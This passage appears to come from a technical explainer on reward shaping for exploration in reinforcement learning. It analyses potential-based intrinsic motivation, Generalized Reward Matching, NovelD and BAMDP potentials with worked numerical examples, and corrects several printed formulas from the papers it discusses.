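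Forbes and colleagues call this result Theorem 2 and prove it from the first potential. They subtract U_F(0)/γ^t from U_F(t). The terms from step t onwards cancel, leaving minus the sum of γ^(n−t)F(n) over the steps before t, which is again −A(t). Both 2024 papers on PBIM print γ^n instead of γ^(n−t) in some intermediate sums, but the final line is correct.

Empowerment is the main intrinsic reward for which the assumption fails. It is the mutual information between the agent's actions and future states, or how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the states that follow. An agent in a hallway with many open doors has more empowerment than one in a locked closet. Forbes and colleagues exclude most rewards of this kind because the reward for being in a state depends partly on what the agent does afterwards. A possible exception is a reward that uses a model of the environment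 to compute the greatest influence any actions could have from a given state, since this would not depend on the actions the agent then took.

Forbes and colleagues (2025) mention retroactively assigned rewards as another case that the assumption excludes. Suppose that, with γ = 0.9, the program credits step t−1 with an extra reward of 1 if the agent turns left at step t. When the agent chooses, the reward belongs to a past step and only the repayment is still to come. Turning left therefore lowers the return from step t by 1/0.9, or 1.11, and an agent that compares those returns will avoid turning left even when left is slightly better for the task. The discounted reward and repayment still sum to zero over the whole episode, with or without the assumption, but the assumption is needed to keep later choices unaffected.

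The rule also requires every episode to end. An agent that could prolong an episode forever would keep its intrinsic rewards and never receive the correction.

### How a reward that sums to zero can speed up learning

The running total is zero at step 0, so PBIM adds nothing to an episode's discounted return, as Forbes and colleagues note. Every policy, optimal or not, therefore has the same expected return from the start as it would without an intrinsic reward. In a maze whose only reward is at the goal, a policy that explores fifty rooms without finding the goal has a return of 0, and so does a policy that stays in the first corner.

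PBIM would therefore not help an algorithm that could compute the exact expected return of every policy. If PBIM makes learning systematically faster, it must be because the agent's credit assignment is imperfect, meaning that the agent makes errors in working out which actions led to which rewards.

A critic shows how such errors can help. A simple way to judge a single action is to add the reward it brought to the discounted estimate for the next step, and subtract the estimate for the current step. Leaving out the task reward, this gives

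F(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

where V is the critic's estimate. Suppose the critic starts out by estimating zero everywhere. The result is then F(t), so an action that leads to a new place looks good and training makes it more likely. A critic that has fully learned the corrections estimates −A(t) for the intrinsic part. The result is then F(t) − γA(t+1) + A(t), which is zero by the definition of A. On the last step it is −A(N−1) + A(N−1), also zero. The program still pays the bonus, but the bonus no longer influences what the agent learns.

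PBIM can therefore guide exploration only while the critic's estimates of the corrections are still wrong. The bonus helps if the agent finds the task reward during that time. If the critic learns the corrections first, the agent continues roughly as though it had no bonus.

Forbes and colleagues give a similar explanation in terms of the "reward horizon". Laud and DeJong (2003) introduced this term in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* for the number of decisions an agent must make before it receives accurate feedback. Forbes and colleagues argue that because PBIM applies the whole correction on the last step, an agent has difficulty discovering that the intrinsic reward is worthless in the long run. The agent follows the bonus at first and later drops it wherever it conflicts with the task. Other GRM methods apply the correction sooner, so the agent discovers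 this earlier.

The term "reward horizon" comes from Laud and DeJong, who regard shaping as a way to shorten the horizon. According to them, the later a reward arrives after an action, the weaker it is as evidence about that action, because other decisions have come in between. In Laud's *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2004), a task has a reward horizon of H if looking H steps ahead is enough to choose well. More precisely, in every state that some near-optimal policy can reach, an action that is nearly best over the next H steps must also be nearly best for the whole task. Laud and DeJong analysed an algorithm that can require exponentially more experience as H grows, but the amount does not depend on the total number of states.

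Laud identifies an ideal shaping reward that reduces the reward horizon, H, to one. It gives the agent a reward equal to the gain in value from moving to the next state, which is similar to using optimal values as the potential, as Ng and colleagues had suggested. In Laud's experiments with a grid and a two-legged walking machine, shorter reward horizons led to faster learning. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022), by Littman and co-authors, also recommends a shorter horizon, along with rewards that create a large gap in value between the best action and the others.

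PBIM can make a task harder by Laud's definition. An agent that looks ahead to any point before the last step counts bonuses without their repayment, so the reward horizon H has to extend to the end of the episode unless the bonuses happen to favour the same actions as the task. Forbes and colleagues acknowledge that most work on shaping tries to shorten the reward horizon, but argue that lengthening it can help here because the longer horizon applies only to learning that pursuing the bonus is futile.

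This is plausible when new places tend to lead towards the task reward. When they lead away from it, the delay keeps the agent on a useless detour for longer. Forbes and colleagues prove that the optimal policies stay the same, but prove nothing about learning speed. They also point out that in easy tasks, the agent may learn that the bonus is worthless before it has solved the task, and then ignore it too early. This happens when the critic learns the corrections first.

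### Subtracting the average reward

PBIM can also mislead the agent early in training. Most novelty rewards are positive, so the agent receives small positive amounts throughout the episode and one large negative amount at the end. Forbes and colleagues warn that the agent may therefore learn that places it visits early in an episode are good and places it visits late are bad. In an exploration task the opposite is often true, because the goal lies far from the start. Theorem 2 does not prevent these temporary mistakes, and the agent needs time to unlearn them.

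Their remedy is normalized PBIM, which subtracts an average intrinsic reward F̄ from each payment before the last:

F'(t) = F(t) − F̄, for t = 0, …, N−2

F'(N−1) = −Σ γ^(n+1−N) (F(n) − F̄), summed over n = 0, …, N−2

Subtracting a constant from every step's reward could encourage the agent to end episodes early, but the last step also cancels the subtracted amounts, which removes this incentive. The running total now sums F − F̄ instead of F, and the optimal policies stay the same as long as F̄ does not depend on the agent's later actions.

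The first paper describes F̄ as the average over prior training, computed in practice as a running mean of the rewards all parallel copies collected within one training epoch. For the DoorKey experiments in the extended paper, Forbes and colleagues averaged over all episodes since the start of training. In 2025 they used exponential smoothing, which gradually gives older rewards less weight. Whichever average the program uses, the correction must cancel the amounts the program actually gave the agent. If F̄ changes during an episode and the program recalculates the earlier amounts with the new value, the total is no longer exactly zero.

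The potential that Forbes and colleagues give for the steps before the end is

Φ(t) = −U_F(t) + F̄/(1−γ)

The added term is the discounted value of receiving F̄ forever. Since it is the same at every step, it contributes γF̄/(1−γ) − F̄/(1−γ) = −F̄ to each difference. For the end of the episode, both 2024 papers on PBIM give Φ(N) = −U'_F(0)/γ^N, where U'_F(0) is the discounted sum of F(n) − F̄ over the episode. This value omits the term F̄/(1−γ), which makes the last reward γF̄/(1−γ) lower than the last line of the rule specifies. The mistake affects only the printed potential, so a program that follows the rule itself gives the correct reward.

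Return to the example with rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.2, and let F̄ be the mean of the three that PBIM pays, about 0.583. The agent now receives 0.417, −0.083 and −0.333. On the last step it receives

−(0.417/0.9³ − 0.083/0.9² − 0.333/0.9) ≈ −0.098

The discounted total is again zero, and the last payment has shrunk from −2.267 to less than a twentieth of that.

Forbes and colleagues also claim that the final reward has an expected value of exactly zero, because it is a weighted sum of terms that each have an expected value of zero. That holds only if the expected intrinsic reward is F̄ at every step, but F̄ is an average over all steps, and novelty often falls within an episode, as it does here. Subtracting F̄ then leaves the first reward positive and the later ones negative. The correction gives the most weight to the earliest reward, so the weighted sum is positive even though the three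 rewards add up to zero. The final step subtracts this sum, so if every episode followed this pattern, the final reward would always be −0.098. If F̄ also includes the 0.2 that the agent does not receive, it falls to 0.4875 and the final reward becomes −0.455.

An episode with unusually low intrinsic rewards can reverse the bias. Suppose F̄ is still 0.583, but the agent gets stuck and its first three intrinsic rewards are only 0.1 each. It then receives −0.483 on each of those steps and about +1.80 on the last step. Until the critic learns to predict this final reward, the agent may associate the end of such an episode with a large reward.

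## Generalized Reward Matching: cancelling the reward before the episode ends

PBIM cancels all the intrinsic reward at the last step, but cancelling it earlier can also leave the optimal policies unchanged. For example, subtracting 1/γ one step after a reward of 1 cancels it as fully as subtracting a larger amount at the end. In their extended paper, Forbes and colleagues use this flexibility to define Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), a family of conversions that cancel each intrinsic reward at the same step, at a later step or in instalments.

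### The matching function

A matching function m(t, t') gives the share of the intrinsic reward from step t' that the program cancels at step t. Each share lies between 0 and 1. The agent receives

F'(t) = F(t) − Σ γ^(i−t) F(i) m(t, i), summed over i = 0, …, t

The factor γ^(i−t) adjusts for discounting, as in PBIM. The matching function must meet two conditions:

1. The shares of each reward add up to 1 by the end of the episode: m(t', t') + m(t'+1, t') + … + m(N−1, t') = 1.
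2. The program never cancels a reward before paying it: m(t, t') = 0 whenever t' is later than t.

If the shares added up to only 0.9, the agent would keep a tenth of every bonus and would still have a smaller incentive to stall or watch a noisy television. If the program subtracted a reward before the agent received it, nothing would be subtracted afterward, and the agent would again have a reason to pursue it.

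At one extreme, m(t, t) = 1 at every step, so the program cancels each reward in the same step it gives it, and F'(t) is always zero. This leaves the optimal policies unchanged but doesn't help the agent explore. At the other extreme, m(N−1, t') = 1 for every t', so all the cancelling happens on the last step, and the formula becomes the PBIM rule.

The conditions also allow a reward to be cancelled over several steps, although Forbes and colleagues only test matching functions that cancel each reward in a single step. For example, the program could cancel half of the remaining uncancelled reward at each step, and all of it on the last step. It would then need to store only one number, the total not yet cancelled. Under any schedule, the reward from step N−1 must be cancelled on that same step because no later step remains, so the first condition requires m(N−1, N−1) = 1. Therefore, no GRM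 method gives a novelty bonus on the step that ends the episode.

### Why the schedule does not affect the optimal policies

Suppose the agent is choosing an action at step t. Before the episode ends, the program will cancel every intrinsic reward it gives from this step onwards, so after discounting, these rewards add nothing to the return. The program must also subtract any uncancelled part of the rewards from before step t. The agent can no longer change that amount, so it lowers the value of every available action equally.

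To write this in symbols, let B(t) be the outstanding balance just before step t:

B(t) = Σ γ^(i−t) F(i) [1 − m(i, i) − … − m(t−1, i)], summed over i = 0, …, t−1

The bracket is the share of F(i) that the program has not yet cancelled. During step t the program adds the new reward F(t) to the balance and takes off whatever it cancels. The result, divided by γ, is the next balance:

γB(t+1) = B(t) + F(t) − Σ γ^(i−t) F(i) m(t, i) = B(t) + F'(t)

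Rearranging gives F'(t) = γB(t+1) − B(t), so every GRM reward is a potential difference whose potential is the outstanding balance. The balance starts at B(0) = 0 because no shaping reward has been given yet, and ends at B(N) = 0 because of the first condition. From any step t, the remaining discounted shaping rewards telescope to −B(t).

If the intrinsic reward is future-agnostic, B(t) cannot depend on the action at step t, and Theorem 1 applies. Forbes and colleagues reach the same expression with a longer derivation. They define the potential as the remaining corrections minus the remaining intrinsic rewards, plus a constant that later drops out, and then rearrange a double sum. PBIM cancels nothing before the last step, so B(t) is the running total A(t) from its algorithm.

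The matching function for PBIM depends on N, which the agent can influence by ending the episode early. This causes no problem because B(t) contains only shares that the program applied before step t. For the same reason, the share cancelled at a step could depend on anything that has happened so far, including the current action, as long as the program can still cancel the full remainder at the end of the episode.

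### Cancelling after a fixed delay

To compare schedules in experiments, Forbes and colleagues use a family with one parameter, the delay D. The program cancels each reward exactly D steps after paying it, or on the last step if that comes first. The example from the previous section, with γ = 0.9, gives these rewards:

| Step t | F(t) | D = 0 | D = 1 | D = 2 | D = 3 or more (PBIM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
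| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.611 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.306 | −0.985 | 0.25 |
| 3 (last) | 0.2 | 0 | −0.278 | −0.895 | −2.267 |

With D = 2, the program cancels the reward of 1 from step 0 at step 2, where the agent receives 0.25 − 1/0.9² = −0.985. On the last step, it cancels the 0.5 on schedule and the 0.25 one step early, so the agent receives −(0.5/0.9² + 0.25/0.9) = −0.895. The discounted rewards in each column sum to zero.

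For D of at least 1, the general rule is:

F'(t) = F(t), for t < D

F'(t) = F(t) − F(t−D)/γ^D, for D ≤ t < N−1

F'(N−1) = −[F(N−2)/γ + F(N−3)/γ² + … + F(N−1−D)/γ^D]

The last line takes priority when the episode ends before step D, and the sum then stops at F(0).

Forbes and colleagues print this rule correctly, but the matching function they give for it has a small error. The function cancels a reward on the last step if t' > N−D, but the condition should be t' ≥ N−D. The reward from step N−D would normally be cancelled at step N, after the episode has ended, so the printed function never cancels it. In the example with D = 2, the function would miss the 0.25 from step 2. The last reward would be −0.617 instead of −0.895, and the agent would keep a bonus worth 0.2025 when discounted to the start. A program that uses the reward rule instead of the printed matching function avoids the error.

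The outstanding balance shows what the potential is. At any step before the end, the program has cancelled everything except the last D rewards, so

B(t) = F(t−1)/γ + F(t−2)/γ² + … + F(t−D)/γ^D

with fewer terms during the first D steps. The potential is PBIM's running total, restricted to the D most recent intrinsic rewards. For D = 2 in the example, it takes the values 0, 1.111, 1.790, 0.895 and 0.

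With D = 1, only F(t−1)/γ remains, and the agent receives F(t) − F(t−1)/γ. Apart from the factor 1/γ, this is the change in novelty since the previous step. Moving somewhere more novel usually brings a positive reward, and moving somewhere less novel brings a negative one. Forbes and colleagues print the potential as F(t)/γ, which is one step too late. That potential would give F(t+1) − F(t)/γ, so the program would need the next step's intrinsic reward before it could give the agent the current step's reward.

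A short delay also keeps the last correction small. Suppose the intrinsic reward is a constant c in an episode of 640 steps, the longest that DoorKey allows, with γ = 0.99. PBIM's last correction is then about −61,000c, because it divides the earliest reward by 0.99 more than 600 times. With a delay of D = 10, the last correction is about −10.6c. Both methods exactly cancel the intrinsic reward they added, when everything is discounted to the start of the episode, but PBIM gives the learning algorithm a last correction nearly 6,000 times as large.

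A fixed delay also removes PBIM's requirement that every episode end, because GRM cancels each bonus D steps later. After T steps, the discounted total of the shaping rewards is γ^T B(T). If the intrinsic reward is bounded, this total shrinks to zero as T grows, because B(T) never contains more than D rewards. Bahrpeyma lists GRM as a method for episodic tasks only, and GRM's published conditions refer to a last step, but for a fixed delay the argument also holds for tasks that never end.

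### What a longer delay changes

Since every delay leaves the same optimal policies, the choice of D matters only while the agent is learning. According to Forbes and colleagues' reward-horizon argument, an agent trained with D = 1 can soon learn that the bonus is worthless, while one trained with PBIM may still be pursuing the bonus when it should be settling on the best policy for the task.

We can see how much the delay matters by considering an agent that adds up rewards over the next h steps and ignores everything later. By telescoping, the shaping rewards in that window sum to γ^h B(t+h) − B(t). The second term is the same for all actions, so only the first term can mislead the agent. With a constant bonus c, γ = 0.99 and a window of 100 steps that ends before the episode does, the bonuses inside the window that are still awaiting repayment are worth:

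- 0.37c with D = 1
- 3.9c with D = 10
- 63c with PBIM

For a fixed D, looking further ahead eventually removes the error, because only the last D bonuses in the window haven't been cancelled, and discounting makes them small. With PBIM, looking further ahead doesn't help until the window reaches the end of the episode.

A shorter delay can be worse, because the agent may learn to ignore the bonus before it has found the goal. Forbes and colleagues give no general rule for choosing a matching function and write that the choice should suit the environment. In their DoorKey experiments, D = 10 gave the most consistent results of the delays they tested.

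### The cost of staying somewhere novel

With D = 1, the agent receives a large positive reward when it enters a novel region, but what happens while it stays there? Forbes and colleagues assume that successive intrinsic rewards are about equal, since the agent usually remains in the same part of the environment from one step to the next. If both are close to f, the converted reward is

F' ≈ f − f/γ = −((1−γ)/γ) f

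This is negative whenever f is positive, and it is more negative in more novel regions. An agent that judges regions by their immediate rewards may therefore learn to avoid staying in the ones it should explore.

Forbes and colleagues argue that this bias is worst when γ is high, because at a lower γ the immediate reward for entering a novel region outweighs it. The formula does not support this explanation. In a region of constant novelty, the penalty per step is 0.0101f at γ = 0.99 and 0.0050f at γ = 0.995. The entry reward is about f at either γ if the agent comes from somewhere with no novelty, so the penalty relative to that reward halves as γ rises. In the DoorKey settings, however, the coefficient α rises by a factor of four or five along with γ, so the absolute penalty roughly doubles or more. The approximation alone therefore cannot show that a difference between the settings is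 an effect of γ.

Subtracting the average intrinsic reward F̄ changes the approximation to

F' ≈ ((1−γ)/γ) (F̄ − f)

The agent now incurs no penalty in a region of average novelty, but it earns a small positive reward for staying in a region of below-average novelty. Forbes and colleagues say that normalization reduces the bias against novel regions by an order of magnitude but creates an incentive to remain in familiar ones.

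Normalization, however, doesn't change the difference in reward between two regions. At γ = 0.99, suppose one region has a novelty of 1, another has 0.2, and the average is 0.5. Without normalization, the rewards per step are −0.0101 and −0.0020. With it, they are −0.0051 and 0.0030. In both cases, the familiar region's reward is higher by 0.0081 per step. Normalization can still affect training, because it changes how good an average step seems compared with ending the episode.

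A longer delay does not remove the bias either. In a region of constant novelty, the agent receives f for each of the first D steps and f(1 − 1/γ^D) on each step after that. For D = 10 and γ = 0.99, each later reward is −0.106f, about ten times the penalty at D = 1. But the agent has received ten full bonuses instead of one, and in practice novelty may have changed considerably by the time the penalty begins.

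The same effect occurs in ordinary potential-based shaping, where standing still earns a reward of −(1−γ)Φ(s). In a navigation example from *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), the potential is zero at the goal and falls with distance, so the agent earns a positive shaping reward for turning on the spot or bumping into a wall, and earns more the further it is from the goal. Raising the whole potential by 1 turns this reward into a penalty of up to 0.01 per step, which changes the behavior rewarded during training but leaves the optimal policies the same.

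Some exploration methods also reward changes in novelty but avoid the negative rewards. *BeBold* (2020) rewards the agent for crossing from well-explored states into unfamiliar ones. A closely related method, NovelD, subtracts a multiple of the previous state's novelty from the new state's novelty and replaces negative results with zero. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (2022) explains that this avoids penalizing the agent for moving back to less novel states.

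But without the negative rewards, an agent could collect the same bonus repeatedly by moving back and forth across the boundary. BeBold and NovelD prevent this by giving the bonus only on the first visit to a state in each episode, which limits the bonuses but doesn't make them cancel. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) notes that NovelD is not potential-based and has no guarantee of leaving the optimal policies unchanged. GRM with D = 1 has that guarantee because it gives the agent a negative reward for moving back across the boundary.

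### Does GRM cover all potential-based shaping?

Forbes and colleagues also claim the converse, that every potential-based shaping reward that preserves the optimal policies is identical to some GRM reward. They conclude that GRM and potential-based shaping describe the same set of rewards. Bahrpeyma's review repeats the converse claim.

The proof starts with a shaping reward γΦ(t+1) − Φ(t) and a matching function, and works out which intrinsic reward F would produce it. Solving the GRM formula for F(t) gives

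F(t) = [γΦ(t+1) − Φ(t) + Σ γ^(i−t) F(i) m(t, i)] / (1 − m(t, t)), summed over i = 0, …, t−1

To avoid dividing by zero, Forbes and colleagues require m(t, t) ≠ 1 at every step. But the first condition on matching functions forces m(N−1, N−1) = 1, so no valid matching function meets this requirement. The construction works until the last step, where GRM always gives a reward of −B(N−1), whatever the intrinsic reward is. This need not equal the shaping reward that the proof is meant to reproduce.

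Potential-based shaping with a state potential is a simple counterexample. In the earlier three-state task, suppose the agent starts in B, where Φ(B) = 0.5, and the episode ends at G, where the potential is zero. Going straight to G takes one step and gives a shaping reward of −0.5, but every GRM reward in a one-step episode is zero. More generally, GRM rewards have a discounted total of zero in every episode, whereas state potentials with a final value of zero give a total of −Φ(s(0)).

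If the goal is only to preserve the optimal policies, adding Φ(s(0))/γ^(N−1) to the last shaping reward closes the gap by bringing the discounted total to zero. The starting state is already fixed, so the addition raises the value of every action at a given step equally. The resulting reward belongs to GRM but differs from the original.

The construction does establish a narrower result: a shaping reward is a GRM reward if its discounted total is zero in every episode and its values before the last step are future-agnostic. PBIM alone can produce the same shaping reward. If those earlier values are used as the intrinsic reward, PBIM's last value must equal the original one, because both make the discounted total zero. In the example for D = 1, giving PBIM the intrinsic rewards 1, −0.611 and −0.306 produces a last value of −0.278, as in the table. Matching functions therefore add no shaping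 rewards that PBIM could not produce from a different intrinsic reward, but they are a convenient way to choose when to cancel a given one.

The proof of equivalence also relies on the false assumption that every potential-based reward that preserves the optimal policies must satisfy the condition in Theorem 1. That condition is sufficient, but not necessary. In 2025, Forbes and his co-authors gave a counterexample, F = R. Adding this F doubles the task reward and therefore the value of every action, so the best action in each state remains the best.

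Like any reward, R can also be written as a potential difference, where the potential at each step is minus the task return from that step onward. But R's discounted total is the task return, which depends on what the agent does. In the three-state task, an agent in B receives an extra 1 if it goes straight to G and an extra 0.81 if it goes back to A first. No matching function can produce these totals, because under GRM the discounted total is always zero.

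GRM therefore excludes shaping rewards that favour good policies over a whole episode, even when they would leave the optimal policies unchanged. A later method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), allows the intrinsic return to depend on the agent's actions and uses learned value estimates to ensure that the task's best actions remain optimal.

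## The potential for visit counts, prediction errors and other learned signals

PBIM and GRM treat an intrinsic reward as a list of numbers, so the same conversion works for a visit counter and a neural network. The meaning of the potential depends on the signal. Under PBIM, the potential is the running total of the episode's bonuses, and with a one-step delay it is only the latest bonus, F(t−1)/γ.

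### Four novelty signals

The count reward is α/n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited its new square in the current episode. In DoorKey, Forbes and colleagues counted combinations of position and whether the agent held the key. The program read both from the environment's internal state, although the agent sees only part of the grid. Ignoring discounting, visiting ten different squares once each gives a PBIM potential of 10α, while visiting one square ten times gives α(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10), or 2.93α. The potential therefore roughly measures how many different squares the agent has visited. With a one-step delay, the potential is α/(γn), where n is the count for the current square.

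Lifetime counts include visits from earlier episodes. In large environments, pseudo-counts replace them by counting visits to similar states in a learned representation. Suppose the bonus is α/√n and the agent has visited a state 10,000 times. Another visit hardly changes the bonus, so within an episode the bonus is almost a fixed function of the state. A bonus based on an episodic count, in contrast, halves on the second visit.

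The ICM reward depends on the last transition and on the current weights of the encoder and forward model. It needs the next state, but the program observes that state before it gives the reward. With a one-step delay, the potential measures how surprising the agent's last move was, so two agents in the same place can have different potentials if they arrived by different routes.

The RND reward depends only on the observation the agent has reached and the predictor's current weights. Its one-step potential therefore measures how unfamiliar the current observation is.

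| Signal | Potential under PBIM | Potential with D = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic count | Ground covered in this episode | Bonus for the current square, divided by γ |
| Lifetime pseudo-count | Total rarity of the states reached in this episode | Rarity of the current state, divided by γ |
| ICM | Total surprise in this episode | Error on the last transition, divided by γ |
| RND | Total unfamiliarity of the observations in this episode | Error on the current observation, divided by γ |

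All four rewards are future-agnostic because the program can compute each one before the agent chooses its next action. An action may still lower later bonuses by making later states less novel, but this is harmless because those bonuses also cancel, including those in later episodes.

No network learns any of these potentials. The program would compute the bonuses even without PBIM, and PBIM keeps a running total of them only to calculate the last intrinsic reward.

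### A predictor that learns during the episode

The RND predictor can train several times during a long episode, so its error on a given room may fall between the agent's visit and the end of the episode. The guarantee still holds because the correction applies to the reward the agent has already received, which later training cannot change.

The guarantee fails if the program recomputes the bonuses for the correction instead of subtracting the ones the agent received. Suppose the agent received 1 for entering a room, and the updated predictor would now give 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 leaves the agent with 0.4, before discounting. That 0.4 is the fall in prediction error, so it rewards learning progress. This may be a sensible curiosity reward, but it does not cancel and can change the optimal policies. If the error had risen to 1.2 because the predictor had partly forgotten the room, the agent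 would lose 0.2 for having visited it.

The same rule applies when the scale of the reward changes. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) divides each intrinsic reward by a running estimate of the standard deviation of intrinsic returns. PBIM can use the scaled reward if it later subtracts the scaled amount the agent received, without rescaling old rewards to the newest estimate.

### Signals that depend on what happens later

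*Beyond Surprise* compares states within an episode using a different normalization, which subtracts the episode's mean bonus and divides by the episode's standard deviation. As a training reward, this would not be future-agnostic, because the agent's later actions could change the reward for its earlier ones. If the raw bonuses in a three-step episode are 1, 0 and 0, the normalized first bonus is 1.41. If the last bonus is 5 instead of 0, the normalized first bonus becomes −0.46.

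Empowerment has a similar problem. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) write it as the variety of the agent's actions in a state minus the uncertainty about which action it took once the next state is known. They use this to explain an earlier finding that empowered agents barricade themselves against flowing lava, even in a tiny corner. Both terms depend on how the agent chooses its next action, so after collecting the reward for reaching a state, the agent could reduce the correction by varying its actions less there.

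Skill-discovery methods reward an agent for learning skills that lead to distinguishable states. A reward based on the state just reached is future-agnostic, but one that credits earlier steps based on the skill's final state is not. The program can make the second kind future-agnostic by giving the reward when the agent reaches the final state. This doesn't work if the episode ends there, because PBIM gives no bonus on the last step.

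This last restriction matters in language-model training. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) measures the novelty of whole correct answers, using RND, the distance to similar recent answers, or a statistical measure of how unusual the model's internal features are. Adding a novelty bonus directly to the training reward made results worse. With separate explorer models trained on the novelty term, the paper reports mean scores across five mathematics benchmarks of 48.93 for RND, 48.06 for the statistical measure and 47.37 for distances. Ordinary training scored 45.63, or 47.28 with four times as many steps.

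PBIM could not fix the direct bonus. If the score arrives with the last piece of text, PBIM removes it entirely. If the program spreads the score over the earlier pieces, their rewards depend on text the model has not yet written. To use PBIM, a designer would need a novelty measure for unfinished answers.

### Choosing a novelty potential directly

A designer can skip the conversion and use a novelty measure e(s) as the potential. The agent then receives γe(s') − e(s) for each move, and the potential is zero at the end of the episode. If RND's weights are fixed during an episode, this is almost the same as GRM with a one-step delay, which gives a reward of e(s') − e(s)/γ. Apart from a factor of 1/γ, the two differ only on the first step, where GRM does not subtract the novelty of the starting state, which the agent cannot influence.

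The novelty potential therefore has the same drawback as a one-step delay. It rewards the agent for entering an unfamiliar region but gives it little encouragement to go deeper. An agent that crosses twenty equally unfamiliar rooms receives a full bonus for each room under PBIM, but only for the first under the novelty potential.

If the predictor learns during the episode, the program must also store the novelty it assigned to each state on arrival, as Devlin and Kudenko's theorem requires. If it instead re-evaluated both states at every step, the agent would again keep a reward for the fall in prediction error.

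### Why NovelD is not a potential difference

NovelD also pays for increases in novelty, but its formula differs from a potential difference in three ways. As *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* gives it, the reward for moving from s to s' is

max(N(s') − αN(s), 0), if this is the first visit to s' in the episode, and 0 otherwise

Here N is the novelty, usually the RND error, and α is now the weight on the earlier state. *Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions* (2022) uses α = 0.5, the value from earlier work. To see what this weight does, leave out the clipping at zero and the first-visit rule for a moment. Then

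N(s') − αN(s) = [N(s') − N(s)/γ] + (1/γ − α)N(s)

The square bracket is the GRM reward with a one-step delay. The other term is a plain novelty bonus that nothing cancels. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.5, the bonus has a coefficient of 0.51, so an agent that stays where the novelty is 1 receives 0.5 per step. The bonus disappears only if α = 1/γ, which is slightly more than 1.

Clipping negative rewards to zero causes problems even with that weight. Suppose a familiar room has a novelty of 0.2 and its neighbour has a novelty of 1. Moving to the neighbour gives a reward of 0.798 and moving back gives −0.810, so the round trip totals about −0.004 after discounting. With clipping, moving back gives zero, and the agent gains 0.798 from each round trip.

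With the first-visit rule, NovelD subtracts a state's novelty on departure only if the next state is also new in that episode, so a route that crosses more boundaries can still earn more in total. The rule also requires an explicit count of visits, which limits NovelD to discrete states, according to *Joint Intrinsic Motivation for Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

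The distortion should shrink as the predictor learns, because the RND error falls for familiar states. A designer who wants an exact guarantee can also treat the complete NovelD reward as F and convert it with PBIM. The NovelD reward is future-agnostic because it depends only on the past and the current move.

### Potentials over what the agent knows

A novelty potential depends on where the agent is or how it got there. Lidayan and colleagues (ICLR 2025) define potentials over everything the agent has observed during training. They use the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), in which the agent starts with a probability distribution over the tasks it might face. A BAMDP state consists of the physical state and the full history of observations, actions and rewards. A BAMDP policy is a complete learning algorithm because it decides how to act after any experience.

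Their example is a caterpillar on a weed that gives a reward of 21 for each step of eating. A nearby bush either gives 150 per step, with probability 0.1, or gives nothing, and each move between the plants gives a reward of −5. With γ = 0.95, staying on the weed is worth 420, while checking the bush and returning if it is empty is worth about 600. But an algorithm that ignores its own future learning never checks the bush, because it compares staying on the weed with moving to the bush for good, which is worth 280.

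Lidayan and colleagues divide the value of a BAMDP state into two parts. The value of opportunity is what the physical state would be worth under the agent's initial beliefs, and a bonus for getting closer to a goal rewards this part. The value of information is the additional return the agent can expect because of what it has learned, which novelty bonuses reward. A noisy television produces prediction errors but no useful information, so a bonus for prediction error misrepresents the state's value.

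Their shaping reward has the usual form, with the history h in place of the state:

F(t) = γφ(h(t)) − φ(h(t−1))

Such a shaping reward is called a BAMDP potential-based shaping function (BAMPF). The strongest guarantee is for meta-learning, where an outer program trains an agent to learn well across many tasks. If the shaping reward is a BAMPF, every learning algorithm that is optimal with shaping is also optimal without it, for the same distribution of tasks. The proof uses the telescoping sum over the agent's whole lifetime. The theorem also shows that any shaping reward that isn't a BAMPF leads to a suboptimal algorithm for some distribution of tasks.

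The bandit experiment tests this guarantee. Each task has two levers, which pay out with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and the agent has ten pulls to find and use the better one. The potential is the number of times the agent has pulled the first lever that paid out, and it resets to zero after the tenth pull. Lidayan and colleagues measure regret, the expected reward lost by not always pulling the better lever. It is 0 for perfect choices and 4 for random ones.

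Across ten training runs, the potential helped the outer program find low-regret agents sooner, and training still converged to the optimal strategy. When the pull count was the bonus, the agents stuck too firmly to the first lever that paid out and never reached the optimal regret. This is unsurprising, because an agent that wins on its first pull and never switches collects a total bonus of 55 over ten pulls, while the levers can pay at most 10. An agent that chooses at random until its first win gets that win from the worse lever about a tenth of the time.

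### A weaker guarantee for ordinary training

Most reinforcement learning trains a policy for one task over many episodes, and a history potential does not reset when an episode ends. The discounted shaping reward over an episode of N steps is γ^N times the final potential, minus the initial potential, so a policy can gain reward by raising the final potential.

Lidayan and colleagues limit this gain by requiring the potential to be bounded and never to fall during training. The rises in such a potential must eventually become negligible. Once the remaining rises are smaller than ε, a policy that maximizes the shaped return is at most ε worse on the task than the best policy. The theorem doesn't establish how long this takes, and until then the shaping can favour a worse policy. PBIM's guarantee, in contrast, is exact in every episode.

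In a task with 100 levers, one of which gives a reward of 10, Lidayan and colleagues used the number of different levers tried so far as the potential, with γ = 0.9. If the agent has tried k levers, pulling an old one gives a shaping reward of −0.1k and pulling a new one gives 0.9 − 0.1k, so a new lever always gives 0.9 more shaping reward immediately than an old one. When no new levers remain, every pull gives the same shaping reward, so the agent has no reason to keep exploring.

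In 32 runs, agents with this potential tried more levers on average than agents that explored only through random choices, and they still learned to pull the rewarded lever every time. A bonus for the variety of the last ten pulls made agents alternate between the rewarded lever and others. That bonus depends only on past and current actions, so GRM with a fixed delay could also convert it, even though this task has no episodes.

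The proof assumes that all episodes have the same length. Suppose the potential has levelled off at c. With γ = 0.99, the shaping rewards total −0.63c over 100 steps and −0.87c over 200, so the agent gains by ending the episode early. To prevent this, the program must add the shaping rewards for the missing steps when an episode ends early.

### Mountain Car and a repaired curiosity reward

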